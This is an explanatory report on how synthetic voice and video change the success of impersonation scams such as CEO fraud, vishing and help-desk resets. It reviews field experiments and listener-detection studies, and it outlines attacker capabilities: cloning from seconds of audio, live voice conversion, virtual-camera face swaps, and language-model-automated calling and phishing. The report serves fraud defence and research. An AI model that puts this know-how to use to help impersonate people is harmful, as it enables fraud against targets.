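# How synthetic video and voice change the success rates of impersonation attacks

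## What does it mean for an impersonation attack to succeed?

An impersonation attack is a fraud or intrusion in which the attacker poses as a person or organisation the target trusts. Most attacks need only a plausible story and a way to reach someone, not special technology. In recent years criminals have also begun using synthetic media, meaning voice, images or video that AI has generated or altered. "Deepfake" usually means synthetic media that imitate a real person, and a voice clone is a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person. An attack that uses an excellent copy can still fail if the target doesn't answer, hangs up, or phones the real person to check.

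Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly in the evidence. In business email compromise (BEC), someone posing as an executive, supplier or lawyer gets an organisation to send money or data. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI describes an AI-assisted version in which an employee receives wire instructions in an email that mimics the chief executive, and a phone call in a cloned voice repeats them.

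Vishing, or voice phishing, is an attempt to extract money, data or access by phone or voice message. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes a criminal kit that phones victims and holds the whole conversation in the synthetic voice of "Carolina", an invented bank employee.

Family-emergency calls target relatives. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of "Max", who phones a grandmother to say that her grandson is under arrest in Mexico and needs $500 for bail and $700 to get his passport back.

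Help-desk impersonation targets the staff who reset passwords and login devices for an organisation's users. Members of the criminal group Scattered Spider, for example, have phoned help desks posing as employees and persuaded staff to reset a password and move the employee's login codes to a device the criminals control. The 2025 update of *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes this method.

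The categories overlap (a call to a help desk is also vishing). A voice clone can exploit familiarity only if the target would recognise the voice, which is true of only some of these attacks. "Max" is a stranger, "Carolina" does not exist, and a help-desk worker at an outside contractor may never have spoken to the employee being impersonated.

### What attackers can now fake

The simplest product is a recorded clone, where the attacker types a sentence and software speaks it in the copied voice. A few seconds of source audio is now enough. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, trained their system on reference recordings of 1.2 to 4 seconds. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), the similarity score for cloned speech was 3.87 with two seconds of source audio and 4.02 with six, and it barely changed at eight. Both teams tested under good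 conditions, on a standard research collection of speech, while audio from a social media video will usually have music or other people in it.

A recorded voice clone suits a voicemail or a short, panicked call, but it works poorly when the target asks questions. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* (Alobera, López and Lasa, published by the security firm NCC Group in September 2025) points out that the attacker must either play sentences prepared in advance or type replies during the call, which leaves unnatural pauses. Automated callers such as "Carolina" avoid the typing by having a language model write the replies.

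Another way around the problem is live voice conversion, in which software changes the attacker's voice as they speak, so a practised con artist can improvise. The NCC Group team built such a system from minutes of public recordings, and reports that five minutes is enough for a realistic clone. They had to remove noise and other speakers first, and training then took a few hours on a laptop with a modest graphics chip.

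Newer research systems don't need to be trained on each target. *Zero-VC* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) converts speech to a new speaker's voice from one brief sample. It adds 20 milliseconds of delay, not counting computation, and runs far faster than real time on a server processor. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have released the code and trained model for a comparable system, *X-VC*. A live clone therefore now requires seconds of recorded speech instead of minutes, at least in the laboratory.

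Live face replacement does the same for a video call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public photo is enough to drive a live face swap on a consumer graphics card, and that the attacker feeds the result into the call through a virtual camera, a program that the video software treats as a webcam. Unlike a video made in advance, the swap follows the attacker's head and expressions, so the attacker can respond when asked to turn or wave.

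Reported flaws in face-swapped video include flicker, errors at the edge of the swapped area, a likeness that drifts when the head turns far, and trouble when something passes in front of the face. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that a single-photo method needed almost no setup but looked worse at high resolution than DeepFaceLive, which uses a model trained on the particular face.

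Faking a face and voice together is even harder. In September 2025, NCC Group had not found a live tool that handled both as well as its own system handled voice alone, and it had trouble synchronizing sound and picture. That finding is more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

### Success as a chain

For an attack to pay, several things have to happen in order:

P(success) = P(reached) × P(engages) × P(complies) × P(no check stops it)

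Each term is the share of people who get through a stage, out of those who got through the one before. A target is reached if they answer the phone or open the message. They engage if they stay long enough to hear the request. They comply if they do what the attacker asks, and the share who do is the compliance rate. The last term accounts for anything that can still stop the attacker from gaining after the target agrees, such as a call-back (phoning the supposed requester on a number already on file), a second signature or a hold by the bank.

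As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and reaches 30% of the targets, or 300 people. Of those, 30% engage (90 people), and 10% of those who engage comply (9 people). If checks stop half of the remaining attacks, 4.5 succeed on average. The table varies the compliance rate and the share of attacks that checks stop.

| Illustrative case | P(reached) | P(engages) | P(complies) | P(no check stops it) | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
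|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Compliance doubles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Stronger final check | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Because the terms multiply, doubling the compliance rate doubles the number of successes. But if an organisation improves its final check so that it lets through one in ten fraudulent requests instead of half, successes fall by a factor of five. If the compliance rate also doubles, successes still fall by 60%. A check that let through a quarter would exactly cancel the doubling. In the starting case, even if everyone who engaged also complied, the attacker would get only 45 successes from 1,000 attempts.

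The early terms matter as much as the late ones but get less attention. *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting*, from the call-screening company Hiya, reports that 86% of unidentified calls go unanswered. This is a vendor's figure and covers calls of every sort, but if it held for fraudulent ones, P(reached) for an unknown caller would be 0.14, and the 4.5 successes would fall to 2.1. Attackers have long avoided this problem by faking the number on the target's screen. The NCC Group team did so alongside their cloned voices, so their results do not isolate the effect of the voice.

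The table treats the terms as independent, but in practice a clone might change several at once. A familiar voice could raise engagement by keeping people on the line longer. It could also weaken the final check, because an employee who is sure they have just spoken to their boss may not bother with the call-back. A call-back that software requires before any payment is sent would not depend on the employee's confidence. This is one reason to be careful with experiments that measure only compliance, which may miss some of the harm a clone does at later steps or count as harm many cases that a decent check would have stopped.

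Researchers also measure "success" at different stages of an attack. A study of phishing emails may count clicks, which is closer to engagement. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, asked 4,100 US adults about scam calls they heard or read, and counted people who "would or might" comply. The NCC Group team got staff at client organisations to reset real passwords, which covers every stage, but they do not give the number of attempts. The same attack could have a 50% success rate in one kind of study and 5% in another.

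### From successes to takings

What criminals collect depends on more than the success rate:

Total takings = attempts × success rate × loss per success

If attackers make 1,000 attempts, succeed at the starting case's rate of 0.45%, and steal a hypothetical $20,000 per success, their total is $90,000. Doubling the number of attempts, the success rate or the amount per success would raise the total to $180,000, and you couldn't tell from a victim count alone which had changed.

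Synthetic media could affect the number of attempts, the share that succeed, and the amount lost in each success. Attempts can rise because an automated caller does not need a person on every line. A familiar voice may raise the success rate. An attacker who convincingly imitates a finance chief can ask for sums that a stranger cannot, as in the Hong Kong case where a deepfake video call preceded a $25 million transfer.

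The third factor, loss per success, varies widely between types of attack. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 BEC complaints with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. For criminals posing as government officials, it records 32,424 complaints with losses of $798 million, or about $24,600 per complaint. Loss per complaint is only a rough guide to loss per success. Some people report attempts that cost them nothing, which lowers the average, and people who lose a lot may be more likely to complain, which raises it. Even so, a gang that switched from posing as officials to BEC could multiply its takings without becoming more persuasive.

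Takings also differ from profit, because the formula leaves out the cost of running the attacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, Lermen and others, 2026), a study of phishing emails, estimated that AI automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, even though the AI emails did no better than those of human experts.

### Compared with what?

The marginal effect of synthetic media is an attack's compliance rate with them minus the baseline, which is the compliance rate of the same attack without them. The result depends on what counts as the same attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call in a cloned voice gets 20% of people to comply. An email making the same request gets 5%, an unfamiliar human caller reading the same script gets 15%, and a human mimic who can do the voice gets 20%. The marginal effect is then 15 percentage points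 compared with the email, 5 compared with the unfamiliar caller, and zero compared with the mimic, and each figure is correct for its baseline.

Comparing a cloned call with an email answers a different question from comparing it with an ordinary phone call. Replacing an email with a cloned call adds the cloned voice, but it also changes the pace, the pressure and the attacker's ability to deal with objections, and an ordinary call would have brought most of those changes. The email comparison is still the right one for a company whose attackers currently write and may soon start to phone. That may be the common situation. Alex Quilici, who runs the call-management company YouMail, said in TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* that text messages impersonating executives were widespread but deepfakes of chief executives were not.

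Comparing a cloned voice with an unfamiliar human caller comes closest to isolating what recognition adds. Keeping the script fixed is hard, though, because a stranger who phones a grandmother will often not claim to be her grandson. He will play the friend, or the "fake lawyer, police officer, or doctor" whom the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists among the usual characters. If an experimenter gives the clone and the stranger different stories, a difference in compliance could come from either the voice or the story.

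The comparison with a human mimic tests whether the software does anything a talented person could not. Finding no difference would be only partly reassuring. Very few criminals can imitate a particular grandson, but the software lets anyone with a clip of him speaking do so.

The measured benefit of using AI in an attack depends heavily on the baseline. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested emails on 101 people split into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help. The automated emails therefore raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over the control, but did no better than the experts' emails. The groups averaged about 25 people, so the small differences among the top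 three mean little. The study tested written messages rather than voices or faces, but the choice of baseline affects the measured gain in the same way for those.

Without a baseline for comparison, a high compliance rate shows nothing about the effect of synthetic media. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built an AI caller that phoned 240 volunteers playing employees of a fictitious company. It got sensitive information from 52% of them. The result does show that an automated caller can hold a conversation well enough to extract secrets from people with nothing real at stake.

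The four groups in the experiment differed only in how much the researchers had warned them, and none spoke to a human caller. A human with the same script might have succeeded with 30%, 52% or 70% of participants. The design does support a comparison of warnings, and 77% of participants with no warning gave up the information, compared with 33% of those with the strongest warning. The caller used stock voices, so the experiment did not test cloning either.

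The NCC Group tests have the same gap. Staff reset passwords for a caller using a cloned voice, but the team reports no matching calls in an ordinary voice. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider's callers first phone a help desk to learn what it asks for before a reset, then gather those details about a particular employee, and then request the reset. If that preparation is what persuades the help desk, a caller using an ordinary voice would have got many of the same resets with the same preparation.

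## How often do impersonation attacks work without synthetic media?

The best baselines come from field experiments, in which researchers attack people who do not know they are being tested. Across these experiments, the share of targets who did something risky after an ordinary call or email ranged from under 1% to 80%. Much of that variation comes from who the attacker claimed to be, and some from what the researchers counted.

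### Phone calls to people at work

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an autodialer called the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff and faculty, once each, during office hours in March 2017. Anyone who answered heard a recorded story and an instruction to press 1. A second message then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity theft. The researchers stored only whether someone had pressed a digit. The recording then said the call was a test and asked whether the story had been convincing.

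The phone numbers were randomly divided into ten groups of 300. The standard call displayed a Washington, DC number and used a synthesised male voice with an American accent. It claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and threatened a lawsuit. The other nine calls changed one or more of these features. The university's human resources department refused to let the calls use its name, so those that posed as the employer claimed to come from an invented "W-2 Administration", named after the US tax form for wages.

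Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.5%) pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit of the number. A few said afterwards that the digits were false. Tu and colleagues therefore subtracted the 37 who said in the survey that the call had not convinced them, leaving 111 (3.7%) as "possibly tricked". The table gives that measure for each feature they tested. The last column shows whether the difference was statistically significant after correcting for running seven tests.

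| Feature varied | People possibly tricked | People possibly tricked | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed caller | Tax agency: 3 of 600 | Employer: 39 of 600 | Yes |
| Number displayed | Washington, DC: 2 of 300 | Toll-free: 12 of 300 | Yes, narrowly |
| Sex of the synthesised voice | Male: 2 of 300 | Female: 10 of 300 | No |
| Caller name displayed | None: 21 of 300 | "W-2 Administration": 31 of 300 | No |
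| Voice production | Synthesiser: 2 of 300 | Recorded human: 6 of 300 | No |
| Accent | Indian: 3 of 300 | American: 6 of 300 | No |
| Story | Reward: 19 of 600 | Threat: 23 of 600 | No |

Posing as the employer mattered most by a wide margin. Caller ID may explain part of the gap, since the employer calls displayed a local number and all but one group of IRS calls displayed a Washington one. But most of the gap remains when both displayed a local number. The IRS calls with a local number possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, while the employer call that threatened to withhold pay, which used the same kind of synthesised voice, possibly tricked 21 of 300.

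The paper's abstract instead calls spoofed caller ID the key factor, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The count was 31 with a plausible caller name displayed and 21 without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The comparison of a synthesiser with a recorded human voice is the most relevant to synthetic media, but it is nearly uninformative. The human voice succeeded with six people and the synthesiser with two. With so few cases, the true difference could be anything from about half a percentage point in the synthesiser's favour to three points in the human's. Both voices belonged to strangers, so the experiment could not measure the effect of recognising someone. The synthesiser also dates from 2017. One listener gave its sound as a reason for distrusting the call, and fewer people would make that complaint about the speech software of 2026.

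The 3.7% is a share of phone numbers dialled, and most of the calls went to voicemail, so it combines the first three terms of the chain (reached, engages, complies). If only one number in five led to someone hearing the message, either live or by ringing back, as 112 people did, the rate among listeners would be 18.5%. The university's reaction may also have lowered the count a little. The telephone office blocked some calls, the ethics board paused the experiment for about 12 hours after complaints, and the journalism school emailed a warning on the first day to its staff, who made up less than 2% of the sample.

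A live caller can succeed much more often than a recording. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four strangers phone 48 employees, using their own voices. The callers said that the employees' computers were sending out spam and told them to fix it by downloading and running a program from a website. Among the employees who had received no warning about such attacks, 46% did so. The sample was small enough that the true rate could be 30% or 60%.

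The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), an account of Jan-Willem Bullée's doctoral research, puts the share who installed the software at 40%. It also reports that 59% of employees handed over their keys to an attacker who asked in person. Among employees who had been given information about spotting fraud, 17% installed the software and 37% handed over their keys. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, from a British centre for research on security threats, attributes some of the phone caller's success to reciprocity. The caller seems to be doing the target a favour by warning them, and the target wants to return it.

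There is little recent field data on phone attacks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the company's annual study of data breaches, puts the success rate of fake text messages and voice calls 40% above that of email phishing. The underlying median click rates were 2% in phone-based simulations and 1.4% in email ones, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The phone figure combines texts with calls, and Verizon's analysts wrote that they "struggled to find companies" that run such simulations. The Arizona and Twente experiments are close to ten years old but remain better guides to an ordinary phone call.

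### Emails from friends and strangers

Email experiments measure more cleanly what a trusted identity adds. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected friendships from public social-network pages and sent students at Indiana University an email that seemed to come from one of their friends. The email linked to a site outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university password. A control group got the same email from an invented stranger with a university address. The researchers counted only people who entered a genuine password, which they checked against the university's login system and did not store.

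When an email carried a friend's name, 349 of 487 students (72%) gave their password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when the same text carried a stranger's name. This difference of 56 percentage points is the largest effect of identity in any of these experiments, and it required changing only the name in the sender field.

A further test showed that the details of the message mattered little. A programming mistake sent 260 students a forwarded message that was addressed to someone else and seemed to have originally come from the recipient. Even so, 139 of them (53%) fell for it.

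Later researchers asked whether language models write better phishing emails than people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) first reported the test on 101 people in which automated emails drew the same 54% click rate as a human expert's. Unlike ordinary targets, the participants had signed up to get targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they expected offers from unknown senders. The comparison was also uneven because the AI researched each recipient and wrote to them individually, while one expert email went to a whole group of about 25. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI could match an expert who had done the same research.

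In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Generic emails got clicks from about 4% of recipients, whether a person or a model had written them. Emails that a model had personalised from public web pages got clicks from 330 of 3,310 people (10%). A phishing researcher who had the same information and spent seven minutes on each target got clicks from 24 of 99 (24%). The last group is small, but even the low end of its plausible range, about 16%, is well above the model's rate.

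The Braunschweig design pushes the rates down in two ways. Staff had received notice that a phishing exercise would take place in the coming weeks, although not exactly when. The team also used only small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, that could run on a single graphics processor. In a small trial on volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than the local models did. The 10% is therefore probably a low estimate of what an attacker with a leading 2026 model could achieve.

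AI changed the time and money needed to write phishing emails more than their persuasiveness. In Braunschweig, the model took about 45 seconds and three cents per email, compared with seven minutes for an expert. According to the email-security company Mimecast, Verizon's 2026 report found that AI assistance had not yet measurably raised the success rate of phishing against organisations, although the amount of AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled.

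Rates in large companies are usually nearer to the Braunschweig figures than to Heiding's. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees; 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the email. In a real attack, those reports would give the security team a chance to act before others clicked.

### Clicking, giving data and paying

These percentages measure different things. Heiding, Czybik and Jacobs counted clicks, which often do no harm unless the person then enters something. Jagatic counted genuine passwords, and Bullée counted people who ran an unknown program on a work computer.

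Many people who respond to an attack stop before giving up information. In Arizona, 58% of those who pressed 1 went on to type digits. Tu and colleagues then excluded people who said they had not believed the call, which left fewer than half of those who pressed 1. A survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Jagatic and colleagues, found a steeper drop, with 19% of respondents saying they had clicked on a phishing link and 3% saying they had given up financial or personal information. Survey figures like these are probably too low, because people do not like to admit being fooled. The blog that the Indiana team set up after its experiment received hundreds of comments, and no commenter admitted to having fallen for the email.

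None of these researchers asked anyone for money, so their results contain no baseline for payment, the outcome that matters most in family-emergency calls and in much of business email compromise. An employee who runs a malicious program mainly puts the employer at risk, while the grandmother in the FTC's example stands to lose $1,200 of her own and may think for longer. But she would also be acting out of fear for her grandson, which no university experiment has tried to reproduce. Any estimate of whether payment rates are lower than password rates, and by how much, would be a guess.

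### What raised compliance before cloning

Impersonating someone the target knows has the best evidence for raising success rates. The Indiana experiment changed only the sender, and the success rate rose from 16% to 72% when the message appeared to come from someone the student knew. Students overlooked clues they could have checked, including a web address that plainly did not belong to the university. Some returned to the fake login page and entered their password repeatedly.

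Knowledge of the target also helps. The payroll story in Arizona worked partly because it matched something that really happens at a university, and a criminal could have found the pay dates on the university's public website. By contrast, almost everyone who explained their distrust of an IRS call said that the IRS does not phone people like that, or that they had already heard of the scam. In Braunschweig, personal details added six percentage points to the click rate when a model supplied them and about twenty when a person did.

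The Braunschweig staff with the most public information about them clicked least, apparently because the model turned long profiles into vague emails. Scattered Spider's callers research one employee at a time and use the same kind of information more selectively.

Evidence on whether appeals to authority work is mixed. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. That test had no comparison group, and a message about grades would interest a cadet whoever sent it. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), where participants said yes or no to sample attacks, authority was the least effective of the appeals used in phishing emails, although the researchers attribute this to the scenario they chose. The Arizona calls suggest a reason for the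 disagreement. A tax agency has far more power over people than a payroll office, yet the calls impersonating a payroll office may have tricked many more of them. Whether the authority would normally make the request seems to matter more than how powerful it is.

There is little direct evidence that urgency makes these attacks more successful, because none of these experiments varied time pressure by itself. The closest test is the Arizona comparison of threats with rewards, where 23 people in 600 fell for a threat and 19 for a reward. The threat of losing pay and the promise of a bonus may have interested people about equally. Urgency may still have most of its effect later in the attack, by giving people a reason to skip a call-back.

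### Why email rates do not carry over to the phone

The 72% from Indiana can't be used as a forecast for a call in a friend's cloned voice because the two situations differ in too many ways. An email stays in the inbox until its recipient has time for it (70% of the successful logins in Indiana came within the first 12 hours), while an unanswered call usually ends the attempt. An email also asks for something routine, such as logging in to a web page, but a caller has to get a person to read out a code or install something while they talk.

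Conversation can help either side. The target can ask a question that only the real friend could answer, and the caller can respond to doubts that would have led an email reader to delete the message. The net effect is hard to predict, and measurements of it disagree. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, email attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time and phone attacks 6.6%. Participants who refused the callers most often cited scepticism or distrust. In Verizon's simulations, phone-based attacks succeeded slightly more often than email attacks. Bullée's callers, who seemed helpful, succeeded 46% of the time with people who were taking a live call rather than answering a questionnaire.

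The first of these studies asked people to judge attacks, while the other two ran attacks on people without telling them. People who know they are judging a call have an obvious reason to refuse it, which alone could account for much of the difference in results. This is a reason to prefer covert tests where they exist.

### How much room a cloned voice has

If a baseline share *b* of targets already comply, a better attack can raise compliance by at most 1 − *b* and multiply it by at most 1/*b*. For Bullée's callers, with *b* = 0.46, a perfect impersonation could add at most 54 percentage points, slightly more than doubling the rate. For the Arizona recordings, with *b* = 0.037, the limit is a factor of 27. An increase that large is unrealistic, because most of the people who did not comply never heard the message. A familiar voice can't persuade someone who doesn't answer the phone, though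 it might persuade more people to return a voicemail.

Voice cloning could make phone calls more effective when the target knows the person being impersonated, just as using a friend's name made the Indiana emails more effective. Before cloning, a caller could claim to be a friend, but the voice would usually give them away. This is the best argument for expecting cloning to have a large effect, but none of the phone experiments tested it, because all the callers posed as institutions or strangers. The argument applies to impersonating a grandson or close colleague, but hardly at all to impersonating a payroll office.

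Adding the effect of a cloned voice to the effect of preparation also risks counting the same advantage twice. A caller who already knows the pay dates, the name of the target's manager and the project they are working on has probably won over some of the people whom a familiar voice would have convinced. A clone may therefore add less for criminals who have prepared more. A criminal with no inside knowledge might have to rely entirely on the voice, and would then find the impersonation harder to keep up once the target started asking questions.

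One older experiment approximates a perfect voice clone because the callers used their real voices. Tu and colleagues describe the experiment, by Aburrous and others, in which female colleagues phoned 50 employees who knew them and tried to get their online banking usernames and passwords. Sixteen employees (32%) gave them up, and the other 34 refused or avoided the request. The experiment had no comparison group called by strangers, so it doesn't show how many of the 16 would have given the same information to a stranger.

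## Can people tell a cloned voice or face from the real person?

The 50 employees in the Aburrous experiment were right about who was phoning them. An attacker using a voice clone has to make the target mistake the clone for the real person, so the attack's success depends partly on whether the target can hear the difference.

Deciding whether a voice on the phone is a machine is separate from deciding whether it belongs to someone you know. Someone may notice that their son's voice sounds metallic, blame the connection and still believe it is him. Or they may correctly decide that a machine is talking and not mind, because companies often use automated callers. In an experiment reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), one participant heard a scam script and decided that the voice was the bank's own AI customer service.

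With an invented bank employee like "Carolina", the only question is whether the voice or face is synthetic. Impersonating a boss or a grandson depends mainly on whether the target believes the caller is that person, since a target who is sure she is talking to her grandson has little reason to suspect a synthetic voice. But most of the experiments have tested whether people can spot a machine.

### Why a detection rate can mislead

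A listener can catch every cloned voice without being able to tell cloned voices from real ones. For example, if half of 100 clips are cloned, someone who labels every clip fake will catch all 50 clones but also mislabel all 50 genuine clips.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the listener calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips the listener calls fake.

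| Hypothetical listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything fake | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50% | 0 |
| Suspicious of most voices | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 50% | 0 |
| Hears a difference | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% | 1.68 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

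Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 80% sits 0.84 above the middle and 20% sits 0.84 below it, so the third listener scores 1.68. Equal rates give zero. (The formula breaks down at exactly 100%, so researchers adjust such rates slightly.)

Even the third listener would struggle in ordinary life, where nearly every familiar voice is genuine. If ten calls in 10,000 were cloned, this listener would catch eight of them but wrongly flag about 2,000 genuine ones. People therefore reasonably assume that a familiar voice on the phone is real, which helps cloned calls succeed.

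### Is it a machine?

Bhatti and colleagues wrote four scam scripts, covering bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and two commercial AI voices did the same, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The AI voices were generic rather than cloned. Twenty-two people in the US labelled each clip as human or AI, or said they were unsure.

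Participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues call this reliably worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, and someone choosing at random among three options would score 33%. Better evidence is d′, a measure of how well people could tell AI clips from human ones, which was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Participants were still often confident. When an AI voice urgently warned of bank fraud, 59% took it for a person, and half of the participants said they were very confident in their answer.

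Participants explained that they had treated "um", pauses and audible breaths as signs of a human, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of a machine. These cues misled them. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so an "um" didn't help tell them apart, and some of the human readers were monotonous. The nine or so participants who had attended security-awareness training got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

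A sample of 22 people and four voices is too small to support firm conclusions. A larger study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), used recordings of 40 people, a clone of each person's voice made from about four minutes of audio, and 40 generic AI voices. Fifty British listeners judged the clones mixed in with the human recordings, and another 50 judged the generic voices mixed in with the same recordings.

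Listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings human, a d′ of 0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. They were much better at spotting the generic voices, which were invented rather than copied from a real person, calling 41% of them human compared with 81% of the real recordings (d′ of 1.30). In the scam-script experiment, however, the score for generic voices was near zero. The different software, the scripted hesitations or just the small sample may explain the gap.

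Both groups heard the same human recordings, but the share judged human fell from 81% to 62% when the other voices were good clones instead of generic voices. Listeners who know that convincing fakes exist may start to doubt real people too. When Lavan and colleagues later mixed all three kinds of voice, listeners judged 72% of the real recordings, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

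The team had removed breaths and clicks from every recording and regenerated clips with audible faults. A criminal could do the same for a voicemail, but not with a live clone.

People did better in older experiments. In 2023 Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people. The fakes fooled them about 27% of the time in both English and Mandarin, according to Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* (2023). Hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved their scores by less than 4%. People who judged the real clips correctly tended to cite the same features, such as pauses and tone, as those who judged them wrongly, according to The Decoder's *Deepfake speech is getting too good*. Mai's team used only one speaker per language and did not use the best speech software of the time.

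Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfake detection in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to Bhatti and colleagues, they concluded that human performance is inconsistent and often too poor to rely on. The pooled average mixes old generators with newer ones, so it probably overstates how well people can detect fakes made with current software.

In a preregistered study (one whose plan is fixed in advance), however, participants did significantly better than chance with both faces and voices (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*). A small edge can be statistically significant, so this result conflicts less with a d′ of 0.1 than it seems to, but it does count against the claim that nobody can hear or see any difference.

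### Is it the same person?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for judging impersonation attacks, because it tested the two questions separately. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 American speakers using a commercial service and only two short recordings of each. One group of 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell this group that any voices might be synthetic, so the listeners were about as unsuspecting as someone answering a phone.

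| Pair of clips | How often the median listener said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and that speaker's clone | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11.1% |

The bottom row shows that listeners were not just saying "same" to every pair. It also roughly represents an impostor who happens to sound like the target's boss. He would pass about one time in nine, compared with five times in six for the clone. Still, only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, while 59% accepted every genuine pair.

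A different group of 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They identified 60.8% of the clones but also labelled 32.6% of the real voices as AI-generated, for a d′ of about 0.7. People listening for identity, by contrast, mistook most of the clones for the real speaker.

In a follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found that median accuracy in judging whether a voice was real or AI-generated was 57% for clips of people reading aloud and 77% for clips of people talking freely. They therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This is easy to do, but there are two reasons not to rely on it. In the identity test, listeners gave more "same person" answers for longer clips, although that analysis combined genuine and cloned pairs. An attacker using live voice conversion is also talking freely, so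 the hesitations and rhythm are those of a real person.

For faces, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues also asked about identity in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (September 2026). They had 24 people each watch 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds and say after each one whether it showed the named person, such as Barack Obama. Some clips were face swaps and some showed real look-alikes.

Viewers rejected 73.3% of the manipulated clips overall and 92.3% of the clips in which a look-alike stood in for a celebrity, so the paper's title overstates the result. But quality made a large difference, and viewers rejected only 46% of a set of fakes gathered from YouTube. Many of the other face swaps came from a research collection published in 2020, and attackers now have better tools.

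Viewers were slightly better at telling real clips from fakes when they knew the face, but they were also more likely to accept a clip as genuine. They accepted 31.9% of fakes of well-known celebrities, compared with 20.4% of fakes of three actors they had only just been introduced to. They rejected 9.6% of the genuine celebrity clips and 28.2% of the genuine clips of the actors. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for the celebrities and 1.4 for the actors. Arisoy and colleagues describe the effect of familiarity as a shift in the direction of errors rather than a general loss of ability.

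They also recorded brain activity and eye movements, in case viewers were registering the fakes without knowing it, and found no significant difference between real and fake clips. The brain measures covered one-second stretches, so a brief reaction could have been missed. For speech, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fakes, but the listeners got no better at identifying them.

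### Voices the listener knows well

Barrington's listeners had heard the voices they were tested on for a few seconds, while a grandmother has heard her grandson's for years. Tests disagree on whether that familiarity helps people tell a clone from the real voice, and most of them used celebrities.

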